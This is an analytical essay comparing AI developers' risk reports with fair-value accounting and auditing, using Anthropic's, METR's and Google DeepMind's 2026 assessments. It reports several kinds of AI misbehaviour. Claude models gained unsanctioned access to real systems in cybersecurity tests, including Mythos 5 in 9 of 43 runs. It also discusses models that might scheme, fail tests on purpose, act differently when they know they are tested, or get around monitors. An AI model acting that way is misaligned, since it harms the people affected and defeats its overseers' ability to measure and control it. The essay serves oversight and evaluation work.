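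Checking was reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. An auditor who rechecked only the valuations that made a company look bad would introduce the same kind of bias. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

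One of the five never said directly that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the reply as a no. METR objected that this turned a missing response into a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The lowest available answer, "unlikely", was a bigger problem because it covered a wide range of probabilities. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 45%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

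Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic asked the wrong question, because its policy required it to rule the ability out, not just find it unlikely. On that reading, even a 10% chance should have triggered the stricter rules. Mowshowitz also wanted to know how many employees would have had to say yes to change the decision, which Anthropic had not stated.

The wording may also have influenced people's answers. Respondents saw the safety level at stake in the survey's title, and read in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated both this framing and the small sample as minor issues. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and had all answered no at first, the result would have been compatible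 with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

A larger sample would not help much if employees are poor judges of the question. METR had run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and that experience made it doubt that people can give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that they could judge the best possible performance of a model they had only just started using. Estimates by Anthropic's staff of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

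METR also questioned the step from the survey to the conclusion. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

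METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR (2026) had reached a similar position in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage, and it would have been less confident then without several weeks of public use.

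Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably correct, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A company deciding whether to release a model can't rely on months of safe public use. For a more dangerous model, the same survey could have produced the same reassuring result, and the outside evidence would have arrived too late.

Anthropic's descriptions of the margin varied. In the system card, it placed the model in a "gray zone" where the distance to the entry-level threshold was unclear. In the summary of its February risk report, it wrote that the model was "far from" fully automating research in key fields, which is a harder task. But in the body of the same report, it wrote only that the model was not at "or very close to" that point. A reader would probably take "far from" to mean a much larger gap than the wording in the body does.

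### Multiplying words

In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic built its rating of misalignment risk from a series of verbal ratings. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the structure claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and divides it into three factors:

risk = chance that misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

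It applies this to three kinds of misalignment. The first is already known. The second is unknown and pervasive, meaning it would affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. The third is unknown and context-dependent, so it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can estimate the factors. Anthropic estimates them in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz points out that the risk levels "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions either.

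Assigning numbers to the words can show how much this matters. **The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.** They also simplify "expected harm" to the chance of a single catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Chance of catastrophe if nobody prevents it | Chance that nobody prevents it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed: 100% | "Low": 0.1% to 2% | "Likely to be mitigated": 10% to 30% | 0.01% to 0.6% |
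| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely": 1% to 10% | No rating: 10% to 50% | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated": 30% to 50% | 0.03% to 2.5% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Included in the next column | "Low": 0.1% to 2% | "Likely to be mitigated": 10% to 30% | 0.01% to 0.6% |
| Total | | | | 0.05% to 3.7% |

The total risk ranges from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 27, so two people could accept all of Anthropic's argument and still differ by a factor of 74. They might reasonably disagree about whether to stop releasing models.

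The extremes are less likely than the middle, because all three factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. In the row for pervasive misalignment, the highest product is 83 times the lowest. If the errors in the three factors were independent, the usual method of combining them would reduce that ratio to about 17.

But the errors are correlated. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if they did. Such a model could both hide its misalignment from the tests and get around the people trying to limit the damage. Mowshowitz objects to the rating "somewhat likely to be mitigated" on related grounds, arguing that if Anthropic had not noticed that a model was pervasively misaligned, it would probably not be in a good position to prevent the harm.

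Suppose that, without strong covert capabilities, the three factors for pervasive misalignment are 3%, 30% and 40%. The risk is then 0.36%. If the models do have these capabilities, suppose the chance of misalignment rises to 20% and the chance that nobody prevents the harm rises to 90%, so the risk is 5.4%. With a 10% chance of strong covert capabilities, the overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.36% + 0.1 × 5.4% = 0.86%

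In this example, nearly two-thirds of the risk comes from the chance that one "unlikely" thing is true, so a sensitivity disclosure for the August report should start with that claim.

Verbal ratings can also make errors in adding up risks harder to notice. Anthropic's formula covers misalignment that arises naturally, and the company separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least "low". Mowshowitz notes that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and leans towards "medium" after reading the same 186 pages.

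Anthropic's February report discussed AI causing a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. Anthropic could also give numerical ranges for "unlikely" and "low", even if the ranges had to be wide.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

A developer can sometimes act without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic does when it treats its strongest models as though they pass its lower weapons threshold. This changes what a developer gains from uncertainty. Suppose, by contrast, that a rule requires restrictions only when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 95%. A company that thinks the chance is 30% can release its model freely. More testing can only hurt the company commercially, because the results will either leave the decision unchanged or force it to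 add restrictions. The company also has a reason to describe worrying results as weakly as it can.

Now suppose the rule requires restrictions whenever the chance is above 5%. At 30%, the company already has to restrict the model, so more testing can only help. If better tests lower the estimate to 2%, it can lift the restrictions. Uncertainty keeps the restrictions in place, so the company has a reason to investigate and to show its evidence. Deutsche Bank had the opposite incentive when it found gap risk hard to measure and deducted nothing for it.

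But a company under this rule also has a reason to exaggerate how much it has ruled out. The survey about Opus 4.6 shows how this could happen without anyone lying. The policy required Anthropic to rule out an ability, but the survey could establish only that employees thought it less likely than not. The rule protects the public only if the company says in advance what probability counts as "ruled out" and asks a question that allows for an answer that low.

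Anthropic now relies less on such rules. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk. This approach may produce more sensible decisions when a threshold is poorly defined. But it depends even more on judgment, and uncertainty no longer automatically triggers a particular safeguard.

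A precautionary decision can also leave readers knowing little about what the company believes. A company could honestly write "we cannot rule it out" whether it thought the chance was 6% or 60%. Users need to know which safeguards apply, but a government deciding whether to prepare for an attack would want to know the company's estimate.

### An attempt to weigh the evidence formally

Statisticians have a standard way to turn evidence into a probability, so a calculation might seem able to replace some of these judgments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers tried something close to this on a safety case from Google DeepMind.

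Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. Gemini had performed poorly on tests of both.

The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 30% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks dangerous stealth should become 76% confident after it fails. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose, or the tests might miss the kind of stealth that matters. If these possibilities raise the 30% to 80%, the same result raises confidence only to 54%. Nobody has measured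 either the 30% or the 80%, so the result depends mostly on the opinion of whoever chose the number.

Overlapping tests add to the difficulty. Google DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Suppose each independent test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Eleven independent tests would multiply them by about 86, but if the nine similar tests count as one, the 11 tests multiply them by only about 3.4.

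For reasons like these, Barrett and colleagues published their verdicts in five verbal categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", instead of as point estimates. They judged that the tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

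The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they reported that "the outputs were not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if there is time. But the verbal verdicts do seem useful, at least to an outside reader, because they show that the argument weakens considerably from the tests to real use, which a single probability for the whole case would have hidden.

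Some of the most important findings required no calculation. In a diagram, Google DeepMind used the label "threat modelling and examples" for its evidence that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found that this evidence was only a short paragraph, which they described as an intuitive analogy between AI systems and employees. Google DeepMind had therefore labelled a judgment call as a stronger kind of evidence.

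They also found counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both incidents show that someone with access to the right system can cause enormous damage under ordinary oversight without stealth, but they were accidents, so they aren't evidence of how a scheming model would behave.

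### What a judgment disclosure should contain

A developer can't turn most of these judgments into measurements, but it can tell readers how it reached them. Five things seem essential, and the Opus 4.6 survey shows how much of this outsiders have been able to learn:

| What to disclose | What outsiders know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 16 Anthropic employees | How long each had used the model, and how much access they had |
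| The question asked | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | The full questionnaire |
| The spread of answers | 11, 3 and 2 at first, then 15 and one unclear | The probability each person had in mind |
| Dissent | Anthropic's summary of why five people had answered differently | Their reasons in their own words |
| What would change the view | Anthropic expected models in the near future to cross the threshold | How many "likely" answers would have been enough |

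Readers need to know who made a judgment because experience and incentives both affect the result. Anthropic's employees know its research better than any outsider could, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model. Accounting research gives some reason to worry about this, since insurers tended to report higher values for securities when they made the estimates themselves. It would be enough to report the number of people, their roles and their time with the model. Their names are unnecessary, and anonymity might make them more candid.

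A small change in the question can reverse the result. According to Mowshowitz, many of Anthropic's engineers were saying by August that models could replace junior employees within several months. Those answers might have been decisive under the threshold that applied to Opus 4.6. The current threshold concerns Anthropic's entire research staff, so the same answers no longer determine whether it has been met.

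The spread should include people's first answers as well as their final ones. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the evidence individually before discussing it, because people who hear a colleague's view first tend to move towards it. A developer could do the same and publish both sets of answers. If five people changed their minds after a discussion, readers could then judge whether they had cleared up a misunderstanding or given in to pressure.

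Dissent needs its own entry because an average hides it. If 15 people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 60%, the average is below 5%. The dissenter may be wrong, or may be the only one who has worked on the relevant system. A two-sentence explanation from the dissenter would help readers more than the average.

The last item, what would change the view, makes a judgment testable. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind to explain in its safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, particularly because the company was trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine it. They also recommend that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in their main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have written that it would reconsider if three or more employees still answered "likely"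 after the follow-up, or if the model finished a typical week-long project without help.

Critics could reasonably object that this produces false precision. If Anthropic reported that its staff put the chance at 7.3% on average, journalists would quote the figure and leave out that it came from 16 people's impressions. Barrett and colleagues withheld point estimates partly because the inputs were so subjective. A developer might also use respectable-looking statistics to hide a weak argument.

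Reporting the spread of answers is a good protection against false precision. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%, which sounds like a finding. Next to the full range of 30% to 700%, it is obviously a rough impression. Developers could also ask people to choose between wide bands, such as below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50% and above 50%, so that nobody could report a decimal point. If respondents can't give even a wide range, the company should say so and publish only the respondents' reasons.

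Words don't avoid the problem, because readers have to guess the numbers behind them. "Unlikely" in the Opus 4.6 survey meant anything from 0% to just under 50%, and few readers who saw only the result would have guessed the upper end was so high. People can also check numbers against what happens later. If Anthropic asked its staff for percentages about every new model, it could find out after a few years whether things they rated at 10% had happened about one time in ten.

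## How claims change tier between reports

Once a model passes the tests of research ability, as Opus 4.6 mostly did, its scores no longer support the claim that it can't replace a researcher. A developer that still believes the claim has to rely on a trend or an opinion. Similarly, when trading in mortgage securities stopped in 2008, their owners moved them into Level 3.

### When models outgrow the tests

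METR's estimates of how long a software task a model can complete half the time became steadily less precise in the first half of 2026:

| Model | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No upper bound |

The first two figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated test. The third comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which adds that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

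A few long tasks can't separate strong models from much stronger ones. Suppose a model that completes h-hour tasks half the time has an h/(h + 16) chance of completing a 16-hour task. Out of five 16-hour tasks, a model with an h of 32 will complete about 3.3 on average, and a model with an h of 128 will complete about 4.4. Luck could easily produce that difference, even though the second model can handle tasks four times as long.

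Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but didn't find one. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with the existing trend, Anthropic had shared a little supporting evidence, and the model had chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. None of this establishes an upper bound, so the conclusion is a judgment call. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

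Companies can move their securities back to Level 2 when a frozen market recovers, but a saturated test stays saturated, so somebody has to build a harder one. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

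These failures are evidence that models can't yet replace researchers, and better evidence on that question than any number of passed coding tests. But METR's staff decided what counted as useful, so the result measures their opinions. Longer tasks also don't stay out of reach for long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, then in eight months models will complete tasks four times as long as today's best model can. Timing people on a two-month task takes at least two months, and Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human times for its longest tasks.

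Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in August. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, than it had been in earlier risk reports. Axios quotes its explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Models still have room to improve on CoBench, the test built from problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic keeps the test hard by leaving out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores don't cover the full original set. If that filter removed half of the original problems and Model 2 can solve all of those, its score on the full set would be about 81%.

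An AI developer could report a transfer between tiers and the reason for it in one line: "Moved from extrapolation to judgment call with Opus 4.6, because the model passed most of our automated tests."

### What moved the misalignment rating

Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, when it called the category "sabotage", and "low" in August. A reconciliation of the two ratings might look like this:

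| Item | What changed | Effect on the rating | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| February rating | | "Very low but not negligible" | |
| New incidents | Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | Up, according to Anthropic | How much they added, and which of the eight claims they weakened |
| Greater uncertainty | Anthropic trusted its arguments less | Up, according to Anthropic | How much of this came from the incidents |
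| New models | Mythos 5 and Model 2 replaced Opus 4.6 as the focus | Unclear | Whether they are riskier than Opus 4.6 |
| Changed methods | Eight main claims replaced four, and honest mistakes no longer counted | Unclear | What the new method would have given in February |
| August rating | | "Low" | |

Only two of the four items have a stated direction, and none has a size. Anthropic would have needed numerical ratings to give sizes, but it could have clarified the other two directions.

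A change in Anthropic's definition of the threat may have hidden part of the increase. The February definition included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August definition excluded honest mistakes, which should lower the risk rating if nothing else changes. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because the harm in OpenAI's recent security failures was mostly incidental.

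The August report covers the period up to 15 July, but Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and UK AISI published its own findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content, names the UK AISI test as the immediate cause of the higher rating.

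Accountants adjust year-end values for later events only if those events reveal something about conditions at year end. If a customer goes bankrupt in January, the company usually has to reduce the value of that customer's debt in its December accounts, because the customer was probably already in trouble. If a warehouse burns down in January, its December value stays the same, because the warehouse was still intact in December. The incidents resemble the bankruptcy because they revealed something about models that already existed on 15 July, so Anthropic was right to count them.

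By the same reasoning, some of the increase may belong in February. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million found nothing else as severe.

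A change from "very low" to "low" may mean that the models became more dangerous, that Anthropic learned in the summer that they had been about this dangerous all winter, or some of both. Readers will probably assume the first. A reconciliation should separate the two explanations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests did not run on its contractors' conversations, about 133 million in total, from May 2025 to April 2026. In its August report, Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Companies treat accounting errors the same way, correcting the old figure so that readers don't mistake the discovery of an old problem for a new one.

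Even printing the previous report's rating would help. ai.rud.is wrote that the risk from automated research "stays at" low in August, but the summary table in the February report rated it "very low". The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic described the risks in all four categories as "low" in a sentence below that table.

### Changes that developers don't announce

Readers can't tell a change in the rules from a change in the evidence unless they know that the rules changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of the public safety frameworks of twelve developers, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. It counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, consequences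 or binding force, who had to act, or what the developer would disclose.

Zhu checked whether the developer's own account of the revision mentioned each material change. Developers had published such an account for eight of the pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published none.

| What the developer's account revealed | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
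| Only the commitment, or the kind of commitment, affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |
| Total | 392 | 100% |

Zhu's headline figure, 64%, combines the second and third rows. Across all 12 pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They left 70% of these 230 changes unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what they added.

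The exact percentages deserve some caution. Claude did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items and largely agreed with Zhu about what had changed, but agreed much less about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. The 64% also depends on how finely Zhu divided the text, since counting by section instead of by commitment gives 49%. On either count, a reader would be unaware of many changes, but the finding that 30% of changes went unmentioned is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the line between full and partial announcements.

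A redline, a document with every edit marked, avoids the problem. Anthropic published one when it moved from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.1, and it showed all five material changes. The written summaries alone would have left two of them unannounced or only partly announced. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and fully announced 28 of the 86 material changes.

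### Changed thresholds and changed evidence

Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later shortened this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A developer that estimated a 2.5x acceleration would have struggled to argue that its model was below the original threshold. Under the new wording, two people could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether it was substantial, or which historical rates to use. The change in wording moves the conclusion further into the judgment tier without any new evidence.

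Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz thinks the weapons threshold became narrower, because it now covers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical and biological weapons. In June, it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher weapons threshold.

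Anthropic's view of what its models could do and its definition of the threshold both changed a great deal between February and September, but someone who compared only the conclusions from those two months might think that little had changed. The new definition may well be better, since many tools help experts without replacing them, and Anthropic disclosed it in a separate section of the August report. Readers also need the result under both definitions, such as "Mythos 5 is below the new threshold but would have crossed the old one", if that is what Anthropic believes.

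Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. Reporting results under both the old and new rules would help, because a company that relaxed a threshold just before a model would have crossed it would have to disclose that the model crossed the old threshold.

### Reconciling when everything changes

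Tracking changes in tier is easier in accounting because an investor who reports a bond in December and again in June still owns the same bond. An AI developer may have a new model, test and threshold by its next report, so there can seem to be nothing to reconcile.

That objection is strong for a system card, which usually covers a new model with no opening value. It is weaker for a risk report, which covers all the company's models and so resembles the accounts of a fund that buys and sells assets. Funds report purchases and sales on separate lines. Anthropic could likewise use separate lines when Mythos 5 replaces Opus 4.6 as the model it uses most.

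Test scores can often be reconciled by running an old model on the new test. Suppose that in February a model scored 60% and the threshold was 70%. In August, a new model scores 55% on a harder test, with a threshold of 75%. The model now appears to be 20 points below the threshold instead of 10. But the February model scores only 40% on the new test, so the change breaks down like this:

| Distance below the threshold | Points |
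|---|---|
| February | 10 |
| Harder test | +20 |
| More capable model | −15 |
| Higher threshold | +5 |
| August | 20 |

The new model is more capable, and the larger margin comes entirely from changes to the test and the threshold. A harder test would normally call for a lower threshold, so readers would have good reason to ask about the last five points.

Anthropic already does part of this by publishing CoBench results for three models. Mowshowitz wanted scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as well. A company can usually rerun an old model easily while it still has it. Running a new model on an old, saturated test is much less useful, because a score near 100% hides most of the improvement.

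Verbal ratings are harder to reconcile than numbers because "very low" can't be subtracted from "low". A developer can still apply its new method to the old model. If Anthropic's August method also rated Opus 4.6 "low", the new models would not explain the change. A developer can also list corrections one at a time. In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system, so readers could see which piece of evidence had become narrower.

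A newer model may score better on alignment tests partly because it is more aware of being tested. Rerunning the old model wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from that awareness, so a developer should report the change in awareness next to the change in score.

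## Who checks the labels, and what the law attaches to them

A developer would write the labels, sensitivity disclosures and reconciliations for its own models, so it could choose the most flattering version of each. Companies that publish fair values have the same temptation. American law therefore requires listed companies to hire an outside auditor, who must follow a written standard for testing estimates.

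### Three ways to test an estimate

The auditing standard is *AS 2501*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to supervise auditors. The PCAOB adopted it in December 2018, and the SEC approved it in July 2019. Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540). Both standards let the auditor test the company's process, make an independent estimate, look at later events, or combine these approaches.

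Suppose a fund values its stake in a private company at $5 million by discounting its $500,000 share of annual earnings at 10%.

An auditor who tests the process looks at the fund's method, its data and its significant assumptions, here mainly the 10%. Under AS 2501, an assumption is normally significant if a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, if it is open to manipulation, or if it involves unobservable data. The auditor must judge the assumptions both individually and together, and must also test the fund's own records for accuracy and completeness.

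To make an independent estimate, the auditor might decide that any discount rate from 11% to 13% is reasonable, which values the stake at between $3.85 million and $4.55 million. The fund's figure is about $450,000 above the top of that range, and the auditor treats this difference as an error in the accounts. If the auditor uses the fund's data for this calculation, it has to test the data too. Infinity Q's auditor also made its own estimates, but it based them on contract terms that Velissaris had forged.

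The auditor can also compare the estimate with later evidence, such as the price if the stake is sold. Under ISA 540, auditors can use events up to the date of their report, usually a few months after the end of the year.

The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. ISA 540 tries to counter this by requiring auditors to consider all the evidence at the end, including any that contradicts the company.

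### What an AI evaluator can do

METR tested Anthropic's process when it examined the staff survey about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shared additional material, which allowed METR to find problems that nobody could have seen from the published result.

Completeness is harder to test. Anthropic missed the January break-in at first because its search left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and it noticed them only while collecting records for METR. It then ran a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. An auditor would want to know how reliable Claude is at this review, and might test it by planting known incidents and counting how many it finds.

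METR also makes independent estimates. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks, with ten business days of access. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based its view of the improvement mainly on one of its own tasks and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. An auditor relying on a company's answers in this way would have to test them first.

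METR's tests of Opus 5.5 were not meant to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader who sees METR's summary in the same system card as Anthropic's threshold decision could easily think METR had confirmed the decision.

Later events are in one way better evidence about a model than about a business, because the weights of a released model normally stay the same, while a private company can lose its biggest customer between December and March. If users discover in June that a model can do something dangerous, it probably could have done so in January with the same tools and prompts. But this evidence comes too late to inform the release decision.

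An evaluator can therefore use all three approaches, but none as fully as an auditor can. The developer controls access to its process, strong models saturate the tests behind an independent estimate, and later events come too late for a decision the company has to make today.

### Grading the argument separately from the conclusion

When an evaluator reports that it "agrees" with a developer, it may mean that the argument is good, or that the conclusion is true for other reasons. METR keeps these apart. In its review of the February case on automated research, METR used separate headings for the adequacy of the information and for analytical rigour, and then gave its opinion of the conclusion:

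| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Did Anthropic present adequate information? | One significant issue, a missing survey response counted as a "no" |
| Was the analysis rigorous? | Several significant issues, including the small survey and a neglected route to danger |
| Does the report support its conclusion? | Not adequately |
| Is the conclusion right? | Yes, because of evidence from outside the report |

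A single grade would have hidden either the weak argument or the reassuring conclusion. METR applied these headings to a whole section of the risk report, but an evaluator could apply them to each numbered claim and also ask whether its label is right.

METR published two versions of this review and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In financial reporting, auditors usually get the company to correct its mistakes before publication, so investors rarely learn what the first draft contained. METR's practice is more informative, since a company that often needs correcting probably makes other mistakes that nobody catches.

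### The October review and the November redactions

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

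That is much weaker support than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. A conclusion that depends on the models' limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve, and two weeks later METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could test its reasoning but not the records behind it. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also formed their view from a document that argues for one answer, and the PCAOB's staff would worry about anchoring in that situation.

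Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But even a rarely used veto can distort what the public sees. Suppose evaluators write 20 reviews, five of them damning, and companies block three of those five. The share of damning reviews then falls from 25% of those written to 12% of those published (two of 17). Nothing suggests that Anthropic ever blocked a METR review, but readers couldn't tell from the published reviews alone. A listed company has no such veto over its auditor. It can dismiss the auditor, but must then disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements about the accounts.

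The November assessment of AI research had different terms. METR saw internal data on training runs, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts of a future model's results. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz notes that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing material, which is unfortunate because bottlenecks would help determine whether the acceleration continues. He gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation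 at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

Access and publication have pulled in opposite directions in METR's recent work on Anthropic:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | The models, and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
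| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | Minor wording and method changes |
| November assessment | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

An earlier project went better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since a developer can describe its monitoring without helping competitors much, but competitors would like to copy the details of how it speeds up research.

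### Whether to verify claims or publish evidence

Brundage and colleagues think confidential access is the way to build well-founded trust. On their four-level scale, the October review would rank near the bottom, because METR relied almost entirely on what Anthropic had written. The November assessment would probably rank higher. The scale measures how thoroughly auditors investigated, so it would complement METR's headings, which record its conclusions.

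Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could form their own views.

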